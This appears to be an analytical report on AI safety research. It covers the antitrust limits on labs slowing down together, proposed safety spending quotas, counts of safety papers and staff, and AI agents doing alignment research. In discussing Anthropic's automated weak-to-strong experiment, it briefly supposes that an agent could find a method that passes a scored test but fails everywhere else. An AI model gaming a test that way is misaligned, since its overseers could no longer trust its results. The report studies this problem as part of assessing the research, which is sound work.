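The state AI laws are less likely to have this effect, because their main duties apply only to companies with at least $500 million in revenue. The federal review system is more worrying. Only a handful of companies attended when officials presented it, according to Nolan's source, and it apparently leaves out open-weight models. Developers of those models avoid the delay, but some of them fear that customers will prefer closed models with the government's approval. If open-weight developers lost business, outside safety researchers would eventually have fewer good models whose internal activity they could study.

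### What competition law allows labs to do together

On 18 September 2026, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google over an alleged agreement to slow AI development. According to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026), the case depends largely on the events of 12 September, when Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for a slowdown and the leaders of the other three companies publicly agreed. The plaintiffs argue that slower progress makes their subscriptions less valuable, and they want to represent paying subscribers across the United States.

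The plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down by itself for safety reasons, but they object to rivals doing it together. They argue that competitors cannot decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous, according to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*. On this view, Anthropic's training delay in November, which it announced as its own decision, would be lawful.

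Under US antitrust law, an agreement between competitors whose only purpose is to restrict output is automatically illegal, even if the motive is good. If a restriction is part of a genuine collaboration, courts weigh its benefits to competition against its harms (the "rule of reason"). Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* contrasts an agreement between labs to slow capability development with an agreement to invest jointly in safety research while each lab sets its own timetable. The joint investment is much easier to defend.

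In the US, the National Cooperative Research and Production Act already gives joint research some protection. Courts judge the research by the rule of reason, and partners who notify the government in advance can be made to pay only the actual losses they caused, not three times that amount. Holland & Knight considers this protection partial, and it would not cover a plain agreement to release models later.

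Officials have generally said that safety work needs no special exemption from antitrust law. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes Stanley Woodward, head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, offering to meet any lab with a concern. It also compares safety collaboration to sharing technical information about cyberattacks, which a 2014 government statement allowed companies to do. By that comparison, labs could probably share newly discovered weaknesses, reports of misuse and methods of defence. Discussing release dates, training budgets or the capabilities of unreleased models would be riskier.

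For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked competition experts whether labs need an antitrust exemption. Most opposed one, but many wanted official guidance. The Chamber is a business lobby and chose the experts itself, so their answers are useful for the arguments but not as a survey of the profession. One expert pointed out that companies have long used safety as an excuse for standards that shut out competitors.

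There is little sign so far that the law has stopped joint safety research. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's top lobbyist, said in September, before the lawsuit, that his company had been working on safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks and did not need a waiver to talk to them. Koenig (2026), in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, reported in October that AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption to allow a coordinated slowdown, so at least some of them think a slowdown is legally risky.

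Official guidance would be of limited help, because it does not bind private plaintiffs. A cautious company lawyer might therefore advise researchers against a joint project that would probably be legal. Such losses are almost impossible to measure, because companies do not publish lists of the projects they decided against on legal advice.

In Gan's model, a common rule that limits labs' capability research produces large benefits. But if rival labs agreed among themselves to cap the share of their compute spent on new capabilities, a court could see it as an agreement to restrict innovation. A government that wants such a rule will therefore probably have to write it into law.

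### Proposals to set the split directly

The best-known proposal, made by Bengio, Hinton and colleagues in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2024), is that major technology companies and public funders should spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety and ethical use. The paper addresses the companies and funders directly, but a government could make this share a legal minimum.

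A third of the budget would not have to mean a third of the compute. Suppose, as before, that compute accounts for 45% of the cost of capability research and 20% of the cost of safety research. If safety received a third of the money, its share of research compute would be

$$\frac{\tfrac{1}{3} \times 0.20}{\tfrac{1}{3} \times 0.20 + \tfrac{2}{3} \times 0.45} \approx 18\%$$

That is three times the 6% Anthropic reported, but well short of 33%. A regulator who checked only the compute could wrongly conclude that the lab had broken the rule.

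Finding staff would be a bigger problem. Safety staff make up only about 3% of employees at four labs, according to a disputed estimate by Glass.ai. Raising that to a third would take nearly ten times as many people, far more than are available. A lab could retrain some of its capability researchers, who already know how the models work. It could also meet its quota just by relabelling work such as instruction training as safety research.

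Even a quota that labs follow honestly may achieve less than it seems to, because the labs in Gan's simulation responded to one by moving compute from customers to capability research. Setting the quota as a share of the research budget would not prevent this, since a lab can increase safety and capability research together.

The Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, prefers a rule that applies only once a company has automated enough of its AI research to create severe risks. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues propose that the government set this threshold in advance. Incentives would encourage a company that passed it to move resources away from its riskiest research. Those resources could go into making further automation safer or spreading the benefits of existing AI.

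This avoids paying for a quota in years when extra money would achieve little. But spreading the benefits of AI can mean serving more customers. Suppose the lab from earlier examples, which has 500,000 research chips and uses 30,000 of them for safety work, passes the threshold and moves 100,000 chips out of risky research. If they all go to safety, the safety team has 130,000. If they all go to customers, the safety team still has 30,000, although its share of the remaining research chips rises from 6% to 7.5%. Both choices may be worth having because both slow the risky research, but only the first gives safety research more chips.

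The plan also needs someone to measure how much of AI research is automated. Anthropic worked out Claude's share of its research from its own records, and a company close to a threshold would have a reason to choose a method that gave a lower number. Fist and colleagues recommend that Congress first require companies to be more transparent about how they manage these risks. The FRONTIER Act, a bill from July 2026, would do part of this by requiring developers to send the Department of Commerce regular confidential reports on the risks of the models they use internally.

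Fist and colleagues are not certain that the benefits of slowing down outweigh the drawbacks, and they worry that a new regulator could concentrate power in a few companies. Their caution is sensible, but it risks delaying regulation while AI changes quickly. The share of research that Claude led rose from under 1% to 26% in six months, so a threshold that Congress debates for a year could be out of date by the time it becomes law.

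## How much safety research is produced

AI safety research produces papers, blog posts, tools and safeguards. Counting them requires first deciding what qualifies as safety research. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project at Georgetown University, tracks AI research worldwide. According to ETO's *How we define AI safety*, the field has no authoritative journal, no single category in the leading research archives and no accepted standard for what to include.

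### What three labs publish

*How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026), which appeared on the website fi-le.net in January, compares OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. It covers 59 posts on OpenAI's blog since 2016, 86 on Anthropic's since 2021, and 233 papers in Google DeepMind's index, which starts in 2023. A Gemini model estimated from each title how likely the work was to be about safety, capabilities or something else. The author counted a title as safety if the estimate for safety was at least 50%, then fitted a curve to each lab's safety share over time. The share fell at Anthropic, rose at OpenAI and rose slightly at Google DeepMind.

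One count of companies' safety publications led its author to conclude that Anthropic's reputation for safety comes mostly from around 2023. This conclusion goes too far because the count missed Anthropic's separate *Alignment Science Blog*, where the company published its work on inoculation prompting and much of its other safety research. The rise the count shows for OpenAI is based on an average of only six posts a year. The count's biggest fault, in its author's view, is that it treats every item as equal, although adding a paper to an index takes much less effort than putting a post on a company's front page.

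Even a perfect count of publications would not show how much of labs' research is about safety, because labs publish little of the research that makes their best models more capable. Suppose a lab finishes 20 safety projects and 80 capability projects every year. If it publishes 15 of the safety projects and 5 of the capability projects, safety makes up 75% of its publications. If it then starts writing about its coding products and publishes 15 of each, safety's share of publications falls to 50%, although its share of the research is still 20%. The author accepts that something like this may have happened at Anthropic as products such as Claude Code became more prominent.

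Google DeepMind's figure has the opposite bias. The company does a lot of scientific research that it can publish without helping rivals build better chatbots, and those papers lower safety's share of its publications. The three curves therefore show what each lab chose to publicise and are poor evidence of how its researchers spend their time.

### Counts of the whole field

Company secrecy affects counts less when they include universities. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* reported about 45,000 safety articles from 2018 to 2023, or about 2% of all AI research. ETO trained a model to find these articles among English-language research, using a very broad definition of safety, and warns that the model sometimes includes articles that don't belong.

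The newest edition covers 2019 to 2024. ETO's *AI safety* lists 11,829 articles with American authors, 21% of the world total, which implies about 56,000 safety articles worldwide. ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* counts nearly 200,000 articles on AI in medicine, roughly 10% of AI research, which implies about 2 million AI articles. Based on these estimates, safety articles make up about 2.8% of AI research.

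Some of the increase from 2% probably comes from changes in ETO's data. The earlier edition attributed 30% of the safety articles, or about 13,500, to American authors. The newer edition attributes fewer to them, which actual publishing can't explain, because this edition replaces an early year with a later one and shows American output growing by 66%.

Safety makes up a larger share of papers at the leading machine learning conferences. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* used a language model to classify all 55,794 papers accepted at three of them (ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS) from 2019 to 2026. *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) did the same for 69,290 papers at ten conferences, including those three, from 2020 to 2025.

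| Year | Safety papers at three conferences | Safety papers at ten conferences (Silva) |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 26 of 3,669 (0.7%) | 34 of 6,946 (0.5%) |
| 2023 | 101 of 6,619 (1.5%) | 160 of 10,736 (1.5%) |
| 2024 | 370 of 8,905 (4.2%) | 580 of 14,513 (4.0%) |
| 2025 | 744 of 12,249 (6.1%) | 1,282 of 20,160 (6.4%) |
| 2026, without NeurIPS | 999 of 11,979 (8.3%) | |

The close agreement is encouraging, but both studies used DeepSeek models to label papers from their titles and abstracts, so they could share mistakes. Silva checked the labels with a model from another family. The two models agreed 98% of the time on which papers to keep for a closer look, but only 85% of the time on whether safety or ethics was central enough to count. A person then reviewed 131 of the disagreements and sided with the original label in 73% of them. These errors are too small to explain a thirteenfold rise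 in safety's share.

Authors also write their own abstracts, and describing work as safety research has become more attractive as funders and labs have taken an interest. Some of the growth may therefore be ordinary research under a new description, which is the problem *Safetywashing* found in benchmarks. Although safety's share of papers is rising, the gap in absolute numbers widened between 2024 and 2025, when the three conferences accepted 374 more safety papers and nearly 3,000 more papers on everything else.

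The definition of safety research can change the totals as much as several years of growth. Silva's count of safety papers fell from 3,172 to 2,182 after a closer look. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) sorted 6,442 papers by how many safety and ethics keywords they matched. It found 2,874 with only safety keywords and 609 with both kinds, so including the mixed papers would raise the safety count by 21%.

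The choice of definition also determines whose problems count as safety problems. Silva argues that the field ignores harm to Black people, and found that none of the 2,182 safety abstracts named Black communities. Silva's definition puts most work on social bias under ethics, which the paper acknowledges partly explains this result. The definition doesn't explain why only three of 254 abstracts about race described the harm in the language of safety, because Silva recorded each abstract's language separately from its category.

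### What companies and universities study

*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) sorted by topic 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. Of these papers, 39% were on improving human feedback, the family of methods that includes RLHF, and 24% were on interpretability. Another 13% were on robustness (keeping a model well behaved on unusual inputs) and 11% on safety evaluations. None covered the risks of AI systems interacting with each other or control, which means limiting the harm a model can do even if it is misaligned.

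Delaney and colleagues looked for three incentives that might explain the pattern: reputation, regulation and making the product more useful. Training on human feedback makes models more useful, as InstructGPT showed. The researchers expected companies to keep neglecting interactions between AI systems, designs that are safe from the start, and "model organisms", which are models that researchers train to misbehave in order to study them. They suggested that governments and philanthropists might have to fund these subjects.

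Universities have only partly filled the gaps. Interpretability was the largest safety subject at the three conferences, with 657 of the 2,328 papers from 2019 to 2026. There were 45 papers on interactions between AI systems, 9 on control and 5 on model organisms. But these counts exclude workshops, reports and blog posts, where a large part of safety research appears.

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) compared five large AI companies with six American universities. It credited each institution with its share of a paper's authors, so a company with two of four authors got half a paper. Safety and reliability made up 16% of the companies' papers on generative AI and 12% of the universities'. The difference doesn't show that the companies care more about safety, because they withhold more of their capability work.

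The researchers were more concerned about what happens after a model reaches the public. They searched titles and abstracts for words related to medicine, finance, misinformation, persuasion and similar risks, and found them in 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers. A keyword search misses papers that use other words, but these shares are very low. After the researchers divided up authorship, they counted only six company papers on behaviour such as flattery and persuasion, and none on addiction to chatbots or relationships with them. Companies have the conversation records that such research needs, and those records could also help people who want to sue them.

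The ranking of the labs depends on the kind of output. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025* lists 21 outputs from Anthropic, 14 from Google DeepMind and 13 from OpenAI, including blog posts. At the three conferences, Anthropic had authors on 51 safety papers, fewer than OpenAI with 74 and Google DeepMind with 107. Anthropic is the youngest of the three and puts much of its research on its own websites. Google DeepMind led only 42 of its 107 papers and helped with other people's projects on the rest.

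### How many people do the work

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimated that about 600 people worked full time on technical AI safety in September 2025 and another 500 on policy, advocacy and other non-technical work. The same author's estimates for 2022 were 300 technical and 100 non-technical workers. The figures come from team pages, LinkedIn profiles and publications, and the author describes the final number for each organisation as an intuitive guess.

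The estimate gives Anthropic 40 technical safety staff, Google DeepMind 30 and OpenAI 15. Glass.ai found many more, including 119 at Anthropic, according to Mint. It used a wider definition that included people working on security or users' mental health, fellows on temporary contracts, and people who report bugs for rewards. Anthropic replied that 119 "materially understates" the number of people whose job is to reduce risks from advanced AI, and that safety is part of the work of all its key teams. Replacing the 85 people listed for these three labs with Glass.ai's 373 at four labs would raise the technical total from about 600 to nearly 900.

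One commenter noticed that the author had always revised the estimates for earlier years upward, and suggested that the current figure might be 50% to 100% too low. The author attributed the revisions partly to finding more organisations and partly to a simpler model, which assumes that each organisation has always had as many staff as it has now. That assumption makes the estimates for early years too high, so the growth rate is less reliable than the current total.

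Safety papers have increased far faster than dedicated staff. Between 2022 and 2025, the number of technical researchers roughly doubled by these estimates, while safety papers at the three conferences rose from 48 to 744. Most of the new papers came from people outside the dedicated safety organisations. Five of the nine safety papers in 2019 had a known link to such an organisation or to a safety funder, compared with 150 of the 954 papers with available text in 2026. Over the whole period, 120 papers acknowledge Coefficient Giving, and 10 acknowledge the next most frequently named philanthropic funder.

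Safety research does not depend entirely on a few hundred specialists. Most of the field's growth would probably have happened without any particular funder's grants, so a funder cannot judge its grants by that growth.

### What labs do not publish

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its researchers to publish. Seven current and former research scientists described tougher vetting and more bureaucracy (quoted in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research*). Three former researchers said the company was most reluctant to share innovations that competitors could use. According to ITdaily's *Gemini Above All*, staff could not publish some papers and had to delay others. *DeepMind Tightens AI Research Publication Controls* reports a six-month delay for "strategic" papers, especially those on generative AI.

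Strauss and colleagues also found that Google DeepMind's publications fell steeply between 2023 and 2024. They suggest that the company may be holding papers back for competitive reasons, and that it has changed from a pure research lab into one that builds the Gemini products. Some of the fall would therefore have happened without any new rules.

Rules like these could by themselves produce the slight rise in safety's share that the fi-le.net count found at Google DeepMind. If the company blocks mostly capability papers, safety papers make up more of what it publishes. Safety papers may face obstacles too, since safety researchers there whom the fi-le.net author knows seem to find it harder to get resources or permission to publish.

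Anthropic's policy distinguishes between safety research and capability research. In *Career update*, the security researcher Carlini describes spending more than twenty hours talking to Anthropic's staff before joining the company. Carlini came away believing that Anthropic does not publish how it trains its best models but thinks safety should not be a competitive advantage. A new employee has reasons to think well of an employer, but the account fits Anthropic's 2023 statement that it generally keeps capability research private. OpenAI's position is less specific. In *Research acceleration* (2026), it promised to keep reporting on its use of AI in research while protecting security and proprietary information.

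A lab can have good reasons to keep safety research secret. Delaney and colleagues point out that a paper on defending a model may help attackers get past the defence, whereas interpretability research is fairly harmless to publish. Interpretability may therefore make up a larger share of a lab's published safety work than of all its safety work. Labs may also withhold safety methods that would improve competitors' products, and some work stays unpublished because nobody wants to spend weeks writing a paper. An outsider who sees no publications on a subject can't tell which of these reasons applies, or whether the lab did any work on it.

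### AI agents as research staff

Until recently, the number of researchers limited how much a lab could study. AI agents, which write code and run experiments on their own, are changing that. OpenAI reported that by mid-August 2026 its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. Before June, the agents' total running time had been less than the human staff's total working time.

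The figure of 3.1 workdays for each human day measures how long agents run, although Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, described it as more than three days of research output. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* explains that 3.1 eight-hour workdays are 24.8 hours of agents running, often several at once. An agent that spends a night on a bad idea therefore adds as much to the total as one that spends the night finding a serious flaw.

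The agents still depend on people. In OpenAI's other figures, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention, and high-level planning made up only a tiny part of the agents' output. OpenAI did not report separate figures for safety teams. METR's *Expenditure horizon* (2026) adds that agents' contribution compared with people's is hard to measure, and that reports are biased towards successes.

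The agents also make labour a computing cost, so a safety team that cannot get chips will now also be short of labour. The median member of OpenAI's research organisation used more than $600 of inference a day at the prices customers pay, or about $140,000 over 230 working days. The heaviest tenth of users each used more than $7,000 a day, or at least $1.6 million a year.

In the earlier example based on Greenblatt's formula, a team with a tenth of the compute and the same staff made about 35% as much progress. If AI agents did all the work and ran on the same compute budget, a tenth of the compute would also mean a tenth of the labour, and progress would fall to 10%. This would be true even for research that depends more on labour than on chips. As agents do more of the research, a safety team's output therefore depends more on its share of the lab's chips.

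### An experiment in automated alignment research

The most detailed test of agents doing alignment research comes from Anthropic. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave them a problem that OpenAI's Superalignment team had also studied, which is how to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. It stands in for the future problem of people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. The score is the share of the performance gap that a method recovers:

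$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{result with weak supervision} - \text{weak model's result}}{\text{strong model's best result} - \text{weak model's result}}$$

If the weak model scored 60% on a test and the strong one could reach 80%, a PGR of 0.5 would mean a score of 70%.

According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*, two researchers spent seven days improving four methods from earlier work and reached a performance gap recovered (PGR) of 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five more days, sharing their findings in a forum, and reached 0.97. The copies' work took 800 agent-hours and cost about $18,000, including model training, or $22 per agent-hour.

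The agents outperformed the people by working long hours at low cost. If the two people worked eight hours a day, they spent 112 hours in total and gained about 0.002 of PGR an hour. The agents started from the human result and gained about 0.0009 an hour, but later gains are usually harder, so this doesn't prove that the people were better. At an assumed but plausible cost of $250 an hour for a lab researcher, the people's time would have cost $28,000.

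The result is less impressive as safety research. According to The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task*, the agents worked with small open-weight models, and the improvement disappeared in production. The problem also suited the agents unusually well because a server could score every attempt. Many of the most important alignment questions can't be scored this way. An agent trying to show that a model is honest could find a method that passes the test but fails everywhere else, and a person would have to notice the failure.

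$18,000 is a small price for agents to spend hundreds of hours trying ideas. Wen and colleagues wrote that Anthropic has far too few researchers to pursue all its promising research directions. If agents can take over the problems whose results can be clearly scored, people will have more time for the rest.

### How experiments limit the gain

Faster workers do not make a training run finish sooner. Suppose experiments take 40% of a project's time and do not speed up, while agents do everything else ten times as fast. The whole project then speeds up by

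$$\frac{1}{0.4 + \frac{0.6}{10}} = \frac{1}{0.46} \approx 2.2$$

Even infinitely fast agents would make the project only 2.5 times as fast, because the team's chips would then be running experiments all the time. To go any faster, the project would need more or better chips, or smaller experiments. If human checking took 10% of the original time and also did not speed up, the gain would fall from 2.2 to about 1.8 times.

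The gain varies a lot between kinds of safety research. A theoretical project that spent 5% of its time on experiments would go nearly seven times as fast, while one that spent 70% on large training runs would go only 1.4 times as fast. Agents will therefore shift safety research towards theory, analysis of finished models and other work that needs few experiments. Labs might produce many more safety papers but learn little more about how training creates dangerous behaviour.

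### Papers, citations and safeguards in use

ETO found that safety articles average 28 citations, compared with 16 for AI articles in general. But citations are an imperfect measure of a paper's importance to safety, because researchers may use the paper for something else. Strauss and colleagues noticed that their data seemed to omit Ouyang and colleagues' InstructGPT paper, which has about 13,000 citations. Including it would have raised the citation count for OpenAI's generative AI research in their data by 73%, from 17,709, and much of the paper's influence came from making chatbots more useful.

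Adoption is a better sign than publication counts that research protects people, but the counts barely reflect it. Anthropic's work on cheaper classifiers counts as one or two papers, yet it cut the cost of running a safeguard enough to make wide use practical. OpenAI's expanded monitoring is a large practical application of control, a subject with only nine papers at the three conferences in eight years. Interpretability had more than seventy times as many, including work on sparse autoencoders, which Google DeepMind has since given lower priority.

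Adoption is also a biased measure, because companies adopt what is cheap and solves a problem they already have. Research on controlling systems far more capable than today's may have no users for years. Research may also fail in a way that helps other researchers, as Google DeepMind's test of autoencoders did, and a count of safeguards would not include that contribution.

None of these measures shows whether a safeguard works. Silva found that 94% of safety papers relied on automated metrics and fewer than 1% drew on evidence from systems in use. To find out whether more research makes AI safer, researchers would have to trace particular results from papers into products and compare the rate of harmful incidents before and after the products adopted them. The companies hold most of the records they would need.
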